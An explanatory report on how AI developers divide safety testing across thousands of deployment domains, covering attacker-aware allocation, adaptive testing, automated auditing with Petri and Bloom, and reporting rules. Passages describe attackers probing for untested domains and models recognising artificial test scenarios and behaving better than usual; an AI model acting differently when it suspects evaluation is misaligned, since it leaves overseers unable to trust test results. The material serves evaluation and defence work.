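| Everything in the first domain | 100% | 0% | 0% | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| Minimum of 10% each, rest divided as well as possible | 63% | 27% | 10% | 3.67 | 2.74 |

An attacker gives the developer a reason to spread its effort among the valuable targets, but not to guarantee every domain a minimum. Equal coverage doubles the loss. A minimum of 10% still raises it by a tenth, to protect a domain that no attacker would choose.

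Developers shouldn't divide testing at random if attackers can find out what was tested. Suppose a single expert team can test only one domain, and the developer sends it to the first with probability 67% and to the second with probability 33%. An attacker who knows only these probabilities gains 3.33 on average. An attacker who can find the untested domain, for example by trying both after release, gains 5 from the second domain two-thirds of the time and 10 from the first one-third of the time, or 6.67 on average. Always sending the team to the first domain limits the loss to 5. Randomised testing, which Kim and colleagues recommend, therefore depends on secrecy that may be impossible to keep once the model is released.

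### When low-value domains still need tests

The example assumes that the last hour of testing in a domain is as productive as the first. It usually isn't, and this can change the answer. Suppose 20 domains are valuable to attackers and 2,000 are worth little to them. Each domain has one weakness, and every test has the same chance of finding the weakness in its domain. The best way to divide 200,000 tests is to make each domain's value to attackers, multiplied by the chance that its weakness survives testing, the same across all domains.

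| Value of the 20 domains compared with the others | Chance that a test finds the weakness | Tests in each valuable domain | Tests in each other domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1% | 326 | 97 |
| 10,000 times | 1% | 1,006 | 90 |
| 10 times | 0.1% | 2,378 | 76 |
| 10,000 times | 0.1% | 9,214 | 8 |

When tests are cheap and find weaknesses easily, the valuable domains soon become safe enough that attackers would turn to the others, so every domain should get a substantial number of tests. Nearly all the tests should go to the valuable domains when weaknesses are hard to find and the domains differ greatly in value. Weapons testing is probably closer to the last row, and expert hours are so scarce that most low-value domains would get none.

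Misjudging a domain's value is a more serious problem. If the third domain in the smaller example is worth 8 to an attacker instead of 1, the loss is 8 under the division that ignores it, compared with 6.67 under equal coverage. A developer that thinks the value could be anywhere from 1 to 8 can plan for 8. The best coverage is then 53%, 6% and 41%, and the loss is at most 4.71 for any value in that range. If the domain turns out to be unimportant, the loss is 1.38 higher than if the developer had ignored it. This is a reason to test domains with a plausible route to severe harm, but not domains where even the highest estimate of the value is low.

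A domain's value also depends on what an attacker can get through it. If people can get the same dangerous information by presenting a request as veterinary work, legal work or fiction, all three domains are worth the same, and equal coverage is best. Testing a safeguard that covers every domain, such as a filter on the model's answers, may then use less of the budget than testing each domain separately.

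Accidental harm has to be calculated differently, because ordinary users don't seek out the model's weakest subject. A pet owner may ask about a dose for a ferret even if no attacker ever targets that subject. The third domain could be worth 1 to an attacker and still cause more accidental harm than the other two together. A developer that divided its whole budget by what attackers want would leave that harm untested, so it has to estimate accidental and deliberate harm separately before deciding how much testing each domain gets.

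## Spending in rounds and keeping a reserve

Estimates of harm are rough before testing begins, so a developer can first run a few tests in every domain and use the results to decide where to spend the rest of its budget. It can also hold some money back for incidents after release. Both plans rely on option value, the gain from being able to decide later with more information.

### What it is worth to decide later

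Economists developed the idea for irreversible decisions. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied the choice between developing natural land and preserving it. A valley left alone this year can still be dammed next year, but a dam is more or less permanent. If people may learn in the meantime how much the valley is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value that a comparison of today's expected costs and benefits leaves out. The OECD calls this quasi-option value, and it arises only with uncertainty, an irreversible commitment and a chance to learn.

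Safety testing meets all three conditions. Failure rates are uncertain, experts can't get back the hours they have spent on a domain, and early results are informative. Suppose a developer can pay for one thorough expert exercise and knows that one of two domains has a fault that would do 100 points of damage, but not which. If it commits now, it finds the fault half the time, which is worth 50 points on average. If a cheap first round would point to the right domain 80% of the time, waiting is worth 80 points on average. The option value is the difference of 30 points, less the cost of the first round. Waiting has no option value if the first round doesn't help show which domain has the fault, or if its results arrive after the release date.

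### Weitzman's rule for searching boxes

The order of testing matters too. In Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), a searcher called Pandora faces several closed boxes. Each holds an unknown reward and costs something to open. She can stop at any time and keeps only the best reward she has found.

Weitzman proved that Pandora needs just one number for each box, its reservation price. This is the certain reward that would be exactly as good as opening the box. Pandora should always open the box with the highest reservation price, and stop once the best reward in hand exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. If a box costs *c* and holds a reward *R* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, its reservation price *z* satisfies

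*z* = −*c* + *pR* + (1 − *p*)*z*, so *z* = *R* − *c*/*p*.

Suppose testing either of two domains takes effort worth 1 point. Tenancy letters have a 50% chance of a fault worth 10 points to find, and veterinary dosing has a 4% chance of one worth 100. The developer should start with dosing because its reservation price is 75, against 8 for the letters, even though the letters have the higher expected net gain (4 points against 3). Finding a severe fault in dosing would end the search, and otherwise the developer can still test the letters.

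The rule fits a red team that needs one severe fault to justify delaying a release. It fits ordinary testing less well, because a developer gains from every fault it repairs and should test both domains if its budget allows. The rule can also fail when the searcher can open only some of the boxes, as is usual for a developer with a fixed budget. If the developer in this example could test only one domain, it should choose the letters.

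Weitzman also assumed that the boxes are independent, which doesn't hold for domains whose faults share causes. When boxes are related, Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should favour one whose contents help predict what is in the others, but found no simple rule. For a developer, that would mean starting with domains whose test results help predict the results in many others.

### A minimum also buys an option

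A shared budget has option value because it leaves money to follow up a bad result, while a developer that has divided everything in advance has none left. But to react quickly, a developer also needs realistic test conversations, a grader with the right answers, and an available expert. A guaranteed minimum for each application pays for these before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for teams that build products on AI models, recommends starting early with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Tests are harder to build later, because the team then has to work out from a live system what counts as success. Teams without tests also face weeks of work whenever a new model comes out.

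Whether this preparation is worth paying for depends on how often the developer will use it. At four expert hours and $100 an hour, as assumed earlier, preparing one domain costs $400. If 1% of domains have an incident that calls for urgent testing during a release, the developer spends $40,000 on preparation per incident. A few weeks' head start may be worth that in veterinary dosing, but hardly in a domain where a failure wastes an hour. Preparing one test set and one expert contact for each of 200 professions, instead of each of 2,000 domains, cuts the cost to $4,000 per incident. However, a veterinary test set for dogs would need additions before it covered ferrets.

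### Two rounds in 2,000 domains

Suppose 20 of 2,000 domains are bad, with a failure rate of 10%, and the other 1,980 are sound, with a rate of 0.1%. In the first round, the developer runs 20 tests in each domain, or 40,000 in all, and flags every domain with at least one failure. This flags about 18 of the bad domains and about 39 of the sound ones. The developer then runs 1,000 more tests in each of the 57 or so flagged domains, which brings the total to about 97,000. Spreading the same total evenly would give each domain about 48 tests.

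| Plan (about 97,000 tests) | Bad domains flagged, of 20 | Sound domains flagged | Margin on a bad domain's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tests each, then 1,000 in each flagged domain | 17.6 | 39 | ±1.9 points |
| 40 tests each, then about 170 in each flagged domain | 19.7 | 78 | ±4.5 points |
| 48 tests each, no second round | 19.9 | 93 | ±8.5 points |

The even split flags more bad domains than the plan with 20 tests each. It also flags 93 sound ones, but if the developer requires two failures instead of one, it flags about 19 bad domains and only two sound ones. A developer that only wants a list of bad domains therefore does slightly better with one even round than with 20 tests followed by 1,000.

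The 1,000 extra tests give a precise failure rate for each flagged domain and, if the domain is bad, about 100 failed conversations that are useful for repairing the model. But far fewer tests are enough to tell a failure rate of 10% from one of 0.1%. In the plan with 40 tests and then 170, the model fails about 17 times in the second round in a bad domain and usually not at all in a sound one. That plan identifies nearly every bad domain and clears nearly every sound one.

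Working in rounds saves much more time when second-round tests are long. A 16-hour expert session in each of the 57 flagged domains would take about 900 hours, compared with 32,000 hours for a session in every domain.

The first round still has to be large enough to catch most of the bad domains. If they fail 2% of the time instead of 10%, 20 tests per domain flag only a third of them, while 48 flag 62%. The developer can't know in advance how many domains it will flag. If 100 domains were bad instead of 20, it would flag about 126, and running 1,000 tests in each would use most of a budget of 200,000. So it should set the size of the first round in advance, but decide how many more tests each flagged domain gets only after counting them.

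### Methods that decide again after every test

Bandit algorithms take the same idea further by using all previous results to choose the next test. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler with several machines to choose from has to learn which pays best while playing. For a developer looking for failures, each domain corresponds to a machine and each failure to a payout.

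The simplest version, called greedy, always tests the domain with the highest measured failure rate. Thompson sampling randomly draws a failure rate for each domain from the range that fits its results, then tests the domain with the highest draw. Domains with few tests therefore sometimes get another turn, as in Morikawa and colleagues' method. A third version, the upper confidence bound, ranks domains by the top of this range for each.

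These methods can save much of the testing budget when most cases are easy to settle. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) compared them with testing prompts in a fixed rotation on JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests. The goal was to estimate which prompts a model refuses at least a given share of the time. When that share was 80% or lower, a greedy method saved between 54% and 84% of the budget. It needed only a few tests to classify prompts that the model nearly always refused, so the remaining tests went to the uncertain ones.

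When the threshold was 95%, more tests had to go to prompts that looked safe, to confirm that they met it. A developer that wants to rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand has a much higher threshold. It needs about 3,000 tests without a failure in each safe domain, whatever order it runs them in, so most of the saving would probably disappear.

Ignoring severity when counting failures would also misdirect tests. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) weights each failure by its impact when using Thompson sampling to choose test scenarios for AI agents. It focuses on small budgets, where a developer retests an agent after every change and can run only a small part of the scenarios each time. Choosing tests for rare domains is a similar problem.

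Active testing instead aims to estimate a model's overall error rate from as few expert labels as possible. A "surrogate" model that needs less computing power predicts where the tested model is likely to be wrong, and the tester labels more answers there. To correct for this uneven selection, labelled answers that were less likely to be chosen count for more. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random selection. A surrogate a tenth the size of the tested model was good enough. But the experiments used standard classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive, and the method did badly in one case where many of the supposedly correct labels were wrong.

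When Liu and colleagues adapted this approach to models that write out their answers, it did no better than random selection. The surrogate was sometimes confident about questions that were hard for the tested model. Those questions had a low chance of selection, so the few that were labeled had very large weights and made the estimate unstable. This is a particular risk in rare domains, such as questions about ferrets, where a small model may be confident but wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore switched to the grouped method described earlier.

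Other methods help to choose among domains that have passed so far. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) took prompts that had produced no failures in five tries and predicted which would fail with more testing, based on their wording and their similarity to other prompts. Retesting the 10% with the highest scores uncovered 25.4% of the hidden failures in one model and 18.7% in another, compared with an expected 10% for a random choice. A developer could use such scores to retest some domains that have shown no failures, but most hidden failures would still be in the domains it didn't retest.

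A deeper second round may not require many more conversations. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) compare a model's word probabilities before and after safety training. They shift the model back toward its state before that training until failures are common enough to count, then calculate how often the finished model would fail. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs and an unlabelled scan that takes little compute, they estimated failure rates down to about one in 100,000, which can take hundreds of thousands of runs with direct sampling. They tested the method on versions of one small open model.

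### Lucky starts and misleading averages

A greedy method can abandon a bad domain after a few good results, as Neyman's rule can after a clean pilot. In the two-round example, about 12% of the bad domains pass all 20 of their first tests.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that this makes measured averages too low in general. A domain with unusually many failures early on gets more tests, which bring its average back towards the truth, while a domain with unusually few gets fewer tests, so the error remains. The proof covers greedy methods, common upper-confidence-bound methods and Thompson sampling.

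Nie and colleagues give an example that applies directly to testing. A tester runs one test in each of two domains, then a third in whichever had more failures, or in domain 1 if they tie. If both domains fail 10% of the time, the measured rate for domain 2 averages only 6%. In their simulations, an upper-confidence-bound method had less bias than a greedy one because it went back to options with few observations. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) works out the size of the bias for a class of such methods.

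*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that the average can also be biased upward, either by stopping when the results look high or by choosing the highest result to report. A sound domain with one failure in its first 20 tests has a measured failure rate of 5%, fifty times its true rate. A developer that stopped there and announced its worst domains would include many sound ones.

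The plan with 20 tests and then 1,000 produces three quite different overall figures, depending on how the developer calculates them:

| Calculation | Average failure rate across the 2,000 domains |
|---|---|
| True rate | 0.20% |
| First round only | 0.20% on average |
| Both rounds, averaging the domains' measured rates | 0.09% |
| Both rounds, dividing all failures by all tests | 1.9% |

Averaging the domains' rates gives less than half the true overall rate, because sound domains with no first-round failures count as zero and the extra tests correct the estimates only for sound domains that looked worse than they are. Dividing all failures by all tests gives nearly ten times the true rate, because the bad domains make up 1% of the list but get about 19% of the tests. The simple remedy is to estimate the overall rate from the first round and each flagged domain's rate from the second round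 alone.

To avoid abandoning the domains that passed the first round, the developer can set aside part of the second round for them. If it spread 10% of the 57,000 second-round tests over all of them, each would get about three more, which would expose roughly a quarter of the bad domains that the first round missed. A larger first round is usually a better use of the budget. Increasing it from 20 to 40 tests per domain cuts the expected number of missed bad domains from 2.4 to 0.3.

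### Automated auditing with Petri and Bloom

Testing 2,000 domains even lightly requires thousands of scenarios, and two open-source tools can now write most of them. One is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, has used on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has now handed to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. The tester supplies a "seed", a paragraph describing a situation. An auditor model invents the user and the setting, conducts the conversation, and can return to an earlier point if an approach doesn't work. A judge model then scores the transcript on a list of traits.

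In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe a tool of the same name that measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. It takes a description of the behaviour, generates many scenarios that might bring it out, runs them and scores the results. The researchers built tests for four behaviours and ran them on 16 models within a few days. Petri suits a first round of testing in a domain, and Bloom suits a second round that measures a behaviour Petri found.

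The main saving is in staff time. Anthropic says that testing one idea about a model's behaviour with Petri takes "only minutes of hands-on effort". Suppose an expert needs half an hour to check the scenarios for a domain instead of four hours to write them. Preparing 2,000 domains then takes 1,000 hours instead of 8,000, and costs $100,000 instead of $800,000.

Long audits raise computing costs. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, running the 170 or so built-in seeds for up to 30 turns each takes a few hours and a "non-trivial" amount of money. The auditor typically uses the most tokens, since it rereads the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, 30 turns cost about $9 at the list price of Claude Fable 5.2, without discounts for repeated text. Twenty such audits in each of 2,000 domains would cost about $360,000, compared with $16,000 for five-turn conversations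 at 40 cents each. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* lists the number of turns as one of the two main ways to control cost. It advises against using cheaper models, because a weak auditor is the most common cause of disappointing results and a weak judge adds noise.

Developers can also cut costs by stopping tests that are no longer producing new information. Petri runs on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, which has cost limits and can end tests early based on previous scores, as UK AISI's *Running Evals* explains. So a developer doesn't have to build a system for testing in rounds from scratch.

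The tools are weakest at checking technical correctness, which is where rare professional domains most need them. Gupta and colleagues recommend Bloom for behaviour that calls for judgment, such as flattery or deception, but less so for checking whether an answer is objectively right. Their best judge agreed well with people on 40 transcripts (a correlation of 0.86), but some of the large disagreements involved very technical or jargon-heavy conversations. A judge could therefore detect that a model is flattering a worried pet owner but miss that it has recommended ten times the safe dose. Testers can write their own scoring rules and give Petri's auditor reference material, such as a table of safe doses, but they would still need to find a vet to supply it.

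A low score can also mean that the audit failed. Meridian Labs tells users to start by finding and discarding results where the auditor got stuck or did its job badly. When Gupta and colleagues changed the model that conducted the conversations, the measured rates changed substantially. If the auditor plays an unconvincing vet, the domain may pass without a proper test.

Models may also recognise an artificial situation and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) rewrote the seeds and added a filter for unrealistic behaviour by the auditor. These changes reduced how often Claude models remarked that they were in a test, with a median drop of 47%. But some of the planted temptations became so subtle that models seemed to overlook them, which made those models look more restrained.

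Absolute scores depend on the mix of scenarios, as in the behavioural audit in Anthropic's system card, so a developer shouldn't rank 2,000 domains by their average Petri score. The developer can use the transcripts to find specific failures, have someone confirm them, and send the domains with confirmed failures to the second round.

### Finding faults after release

Skipping tests in rare domains and waiting for complaints could save a developer money, but the complaints would probably come too late. In a domain with 100 conversations a week and a failure rate of one in a thousand, one failure occurs every ten weeks on average. If users report a tenth of failures, the developer receives about one report every two years, and by then it has probably replaced the model. Running 1,000 test conversations, as many as the domain produces in ten weeks, would take an afternoon and cost $400.

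Complaints are more useful when a domain is badly broken. With a failure rate of 10%, the same domain would have ten failures and one report a week, so it would stand out within a month. But at that reporting rate, about ten failures occur for every report, and the amount of traffic affects only how long they take to occur. Waiting for complaints is therefore acceptable if each failure wastes an hour, but not if each kills an animal. Waiting is even worse where users can't see the damage, because they may report only one failure in a thousand, or none.

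An AI grader can check conversations without waiting for users to complain. Checking all 200,000 weekly conversations from 2,000 such domains would cost around $6,000 a week, at about 3 cents each, assuming the company's privacy rules allow it. The first failure would turn up after about ten weeks on average instead of two years. However, the grader needs the correct dose to detect a wrong one, so the developer still needs the expert knowledge that a guaranteed minimum would have paid for. Anthropic also warns that teams that find problems only in live use get stuck reacting to them, and that fixing one failure can create others.

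A staged release, which gives the model to a small share of users first, works well for common uses. If 10% of users get the model, a domain that normally has 40,000 conversations a week has 4,000, and at one failure per thousand conversations it produces four failures in the first week. The rare domain has only ten conversations a week during that stage, so the developer would wait about 19 years for a report. Choosing the first users for their ability to catch mistakes would help more than choosing them at random. For example, the developer could offer dosing advice to veterinary practices for a few months before offering it to pet owners.

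The developer can also restrict a domain by having the model decline to give doses there until someone has tested it. This resembles leaving the valley undammed, because the developer can lift a restriction later but can't undo a death. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) lets the searcher in Weitzman's problem take a box without opening it. The searcher saves the fee, but the contents may be worse than expected, as a model may be when a developer releases it into an untested domain.

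Suppose each of 10,000 conversations about dosing saves an hour of work, worth 1 point, and a failure does 500 points of damage. The failure rate is either 0.1% or 2%, and the developer considers both equally likely.

| Choice | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Release untested | −42,500 points |
| Restrict permanently | 0 |
| Restrict, test, and release only if the failure rate is 0.1% | +2,500 points, less the cost of testing |

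About 500 test conversations, costing $200, would usually settle which rate is right. Testing first is still the best choice even if the developer thinks the higher rate has only a 2% chance of being right. In that case, testing first gains 4,900 points on average, compared with 3,100 for releasing untested.

If a failure does only 1 point of damage, the model is worth releasing at either failure rate, so the tests can't change that decision. They could still show the developer what to repair, but the developer can reasonably rely on complaints for that. In domains with severe failures, restricting the model also has drawbacks. The developer needs a filter that recognises questions about doses without blocking other questions about pets, and an owner who gets no answer may guess the dose.

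## Reporting which domains were tested and how much

A vet deciding whether to trust a model's doses needs to know how many dosing conversations the developer tested, who checked the answers and how many were wrong. An overall safety score doesn't include these facts. Someone judging how the developer divided its whole budget needs them for every domain, and also needs to know how and when the developer drew up its list of domains, because splitting or merging domains changes how many tests each subject gets.

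### A coverage table

The developer could publish these facts in a coverage table. The one below covers five domains from the running example. Each rare domain gets at least 50 tests, and the remaining tests are allocated by traffic. All the figures are invented.

| | Everyday writing | Programming | Veterinary dosing | Tenancy letters in Hindi | Tenancy letters in Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
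| Exposure | 20% | 30% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Random tests | 25,000 | 37,500 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Failures | 25 | 15 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Upper limit on failure rate (95% confidence) | 0.14% | 0.06% | 9.1% | 5.8% | None |
| Answers checked by a person | 250 | 400 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Expert hours | 10 | 60 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Failures on questions chosen by experts | 3 of 40 | 22 of 300 | 6 of 30 | 0 of 20 | – |
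| Inferred from other domains | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Refusal of harmful requests, from Hindi |
| Not tested | Less common languages | Jobs longer than an hour | Horses, ferrets | Law outside Uttar Pradesh | Everything |

In veterinary dosing, one failure in 50 tests is a measured rate of 2%, but the true rate could be as high as 9.1%. A vet also chose 30 questions that looked likely to cause trouble, and the model got six of them wrong. Those results are in a separate row from the random tests.

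The Hindi letters had no failures, but a lawyer read only ten of the 50 answers and an AI grader judged the rest. A reader who doesn't trust that grader on Indian rent law can count only the lawyer's ten, and zero failures in ten answers rules out only failure rates above 26%.

The developer found nobody to grade letters in Tamil, so it ran no tests in that language. It assumes that the model refuses harmful requests as reliably in Tamil as in Hindi. This inference is weak because identical prompts often got different safety judgments across South Asian languages in Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's study. The column is still useful because a tenants' advice service in Chennai can see from it that it has to do its own testing.

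A short note with the table should give the source of the domain list, the date the developer finalized it, and the estimated share of traffic that falls outside it.

### How a report can mislead

An average failure rate can hide a domain where the model performs very badly. If the model gets 15 of 50 dosing conversations wrong, those failures add less than 0.01 percentage points to a failure rate calculated over 200,000 tests. A report may have this problem if it gives a single overall rate and no figure for the worst domains.

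A developer can get a similar effect by merging categories after it has seen the results. Suppose dosing had five failures in 50 tests, while nine other domains about pets had none in 450. Merging all ten into "pet care" would produce a failure rate of 1%, although dosing's own rate was 10%. Readers have reason to be suspicious if the list of domains has changed since the last release without explanation, or if one domain has 500 tests and similar domains have 50. A developer can avoid this suspicion by publishing its list before testing.

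Easy tests also dilute bad results. If a model fails on 100 of 1,000 difficult prompts, adding 9,000 prompts that it always handles well reduces the failure rate from 10% to 1%. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) in a series by an international network of AI evaluation institutes, warns that a test on which every model scores very high doesn't show how they differ. If the previous model also scored nearly 100% on a large test, that suggests the test is too easy. But a near-perfect score on a random sample of real conversations may mean that the model is safe in ordinary use, so the reader needs to know how the developer chose the prompts.

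A minimum of 50 tests per domain is easy to meet with poor prompts. The developer could write one template and change only the name of the profession, or machine-translate English questions about deposits into Hindi without changing the references to English law. It is a warning sign when domains all have exactly the minimum number of tests, with no expert hours and no native speaker among the graders. Publishing a few randomly chosen conversations from each domain would expose much of this. If 40% of a domain's prompts are unusable, a random sample of five has a 92% chance of including at least one of them.

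"No failures found" means little without a sample size, since 20 tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 13.9%. ISED recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%. But the simple formula used earlier to interpret Anthropic's margins gives a margin of zero whenever no failures are found, regardless of the number of tests, so a developer that reports "0% ± 0" has used the wrong formula.

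### What the rules require

Neither the EU's rules for general-purpose models nor California's law on frontier AI requires developers to test by deployment domain. The closest equivalent is the EU's rule on high-risk uses, which applies to anyone who provides a system for one of those uses.

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones, got additional questions.

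Developers can meet the model duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part for models with systemic risk, which the chairs of the drafting group wrote on the assumption that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Every company that signs has to consider four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
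- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

These are areas of harm, not deployment domains. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include risks to public mental health and non-human welfare. But a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities and significantly affect the EU market, so a model recommending the wrong dose for a ferret wouldn't qualify.

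For the risks it covers, the Code requires much of what a coverage table would contain. A company must give the AI Office all relevant test results, its assumptions about how people will use the model, and a description of the resources its evaluators had. Tests must match the expected context of use, for example by giving the model the tools it will have in use. The company must also supply at least five random samples from each evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. If one evaluation covered 2,000 domains equally, five samples would have only a 0.25% chance of including one on veterinary dosing.

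The AI Office gets this report with only the redactions that national security laws require. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The EU's duties for high-risk systems depend on what people use the system for. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, include scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets a loan, but not veterinary dosing or tenancy letters. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed rules for some high-risk systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028.

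The current text of the European Commission's *Article 9*, on risk management, requires a provider to test a high-risk system before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, so the provider can't choose a convenient threshold after seeing the results. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard as well as in total, so a low total can't make up for one dangerous hazard. Article 9 doesn't set a number of tests, but a strict threshold implies one. For example, showing that a system fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 tests without a failure.

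The European Commission's *Article 25* treats a company that changes a general-purpose system's purpose to a high-risk use as the system's provider, so a firm that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants has to test it for that use. The original provider must hand over technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies the model inside it.

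This arrangement makes thorough testing more affordable. A firm with one domain can run 3,000 test conversations for about $1,200 plus expert grading, while the model's developer would need 6 million conversations to cover 2,000 domains as thoroughly. But the developer only has to disclose the limitations it knows about, so it has less to disclose if it tests less. And when a pet owner asks a general chatbot what dose to give, Article 9 doesn't require anyone to test that use, because it isn't high-risk.

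California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to publish each new model's supported languages, types of output and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how far outside evaluators took part, and a system card can contain all of this information.

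A developer could therefore list Hindi as a supported language and legal drafting as an intended use without reporting a test of either. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Wrong doses given in a thousand separate homes wouldn't count, however much harm they did in total. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't prohibit such statements about safety in ordinary domains, though consumer law might.

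### Proposed reporting formats

Researchers have designed standard formats to make reports easier to compare. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of the languages and kinds of input evaluated, the results of capability and safety tests, and any outside risk assessments. It also proposes that developers publish a procedure for challenging a claim, which would help a vet who found a wrong dose.

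Their format has no field for deployment domains, numbers of tests or expert hours. They point out that a claim of multilingual support doesn't show which languages anyone tested, which is a weakness of California's list of supported languages. But a list of tested languages can also mislead, since their own example for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, names 63 evaluated languages, including Hindi and Tamil, and contains no safety results.

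Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, offer a partial remedy for misleading averages. They trace each score through up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index, a single benchmark, a "split" (one part of a benchmark, such as algebra in a mathematics test) and the scoring rule. If a safety benchmark had a split for veterinary dosing, a reader could look beyond the average and see the 15 failures in 50 tests. Reuel, Chim and colleagues already have a working tool for this format and have applied it to 5,816 models.

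However, these levels depend on which benchmarks exist. Nobody has to list a domain that has no benchmark, so the results wouldn't show that tenancy letters in Tamil had gone untested. A coverage table starts from a list of uses, so it can include an empty column for a use that nobody tested.

ISED's guidance comes closest to describing what belongs in each column. ISED asks evaluators to name the context of use, such as healthcare or software development, and to give enough detail for readers to judge how far the results apply elsewhere. It also asks them to describe the languages in the test, how far people checked automated grades, and their own ties to the developer. But the guidance covers reports on individual evaluations, and ISED doesn't ask for a list of contexts that nobody evaluated. A developer could fill that gap by giving each domain its own split in an Evaluation Card and publishing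 the full list of domains alongside it.

### Who should see the figures

A full coverage table could show attackers which domains have had little testing. Keeping the table secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can also find weak domains by trying them. Sending 20 requests in each of 20 promising domains takes only 400 requests, a small job for an automated tool. But a published table would still help attackers who wouldn't go to that trouble.

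ISED recommends giving different audiences different amounts of detail. The public would get enough to understand the results, trusted bodies such as governments could get sensitive material under controls, and developers would get the full findings, including weaknesses they need to repair. Evaluators would withhold weapons questions and methods for getting past safeguards, but explain how they built and checked the tests. ISED also recommends keeping a large part of each test set secret so that developers can't train models on it. Evaluators could keep those prompts secret and still publish a coverage table, which contains only counts.

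For dangerous domains, the developer could give auditors the exact figures and publish only a range, such as "more than 1,000 tests". The EU's Code already takes a similar approach to systemic risks. California lets developers redact information to protect public safety or trade secrets, among other reasons, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Describing redactions in the same way in a coverage table would let readers distinguish a domain with secret results from one that nobody tested.

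Disclosing the figures only to auditors works poorly for ordinary domains, because it keeps them from the people most likely to act on them. For veterinary dosing, those people are vets and the companies that write software for them. An attacker gains little from learning that the developer didn't test ferret doses, unless the same conversations could reveal something dangerous, such as how much of a sedative would kill a person.

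Reporting also takes a little time. If the developer labels every test with its domain, software can fill in the counts and calculate the limits, but staff still have to write down what they inferred and what they left out. At five minutes per domain, that takes about 167 hours for 2,000 domains, or a month of full-time work for one person, compared with the 8,000 hours estimated earlier for writing the scenarios and rubrics.

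Competition is a more serious obstacle, because a developer that publishes bad results can look worse than one that publishes nothing. California's legislature noted that voluntary reporting was inconsistent and made standard reports on catastrophic risk mandatory. A similar requirement for deployment domains would stop companies from gaining an advantage by staying silent, but it would also give them a reason to fill empty columns with template prompts that take little effort to write. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting rules can encourage such gaming.

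An auditor could check whether a developer had used only generic prompts in some domains by choosing 100 domains at random and reading five conversations from each. This would take about eight hours at a minute per conversation. If 5% of the developer's domains had only generic prompts, the sample would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them.
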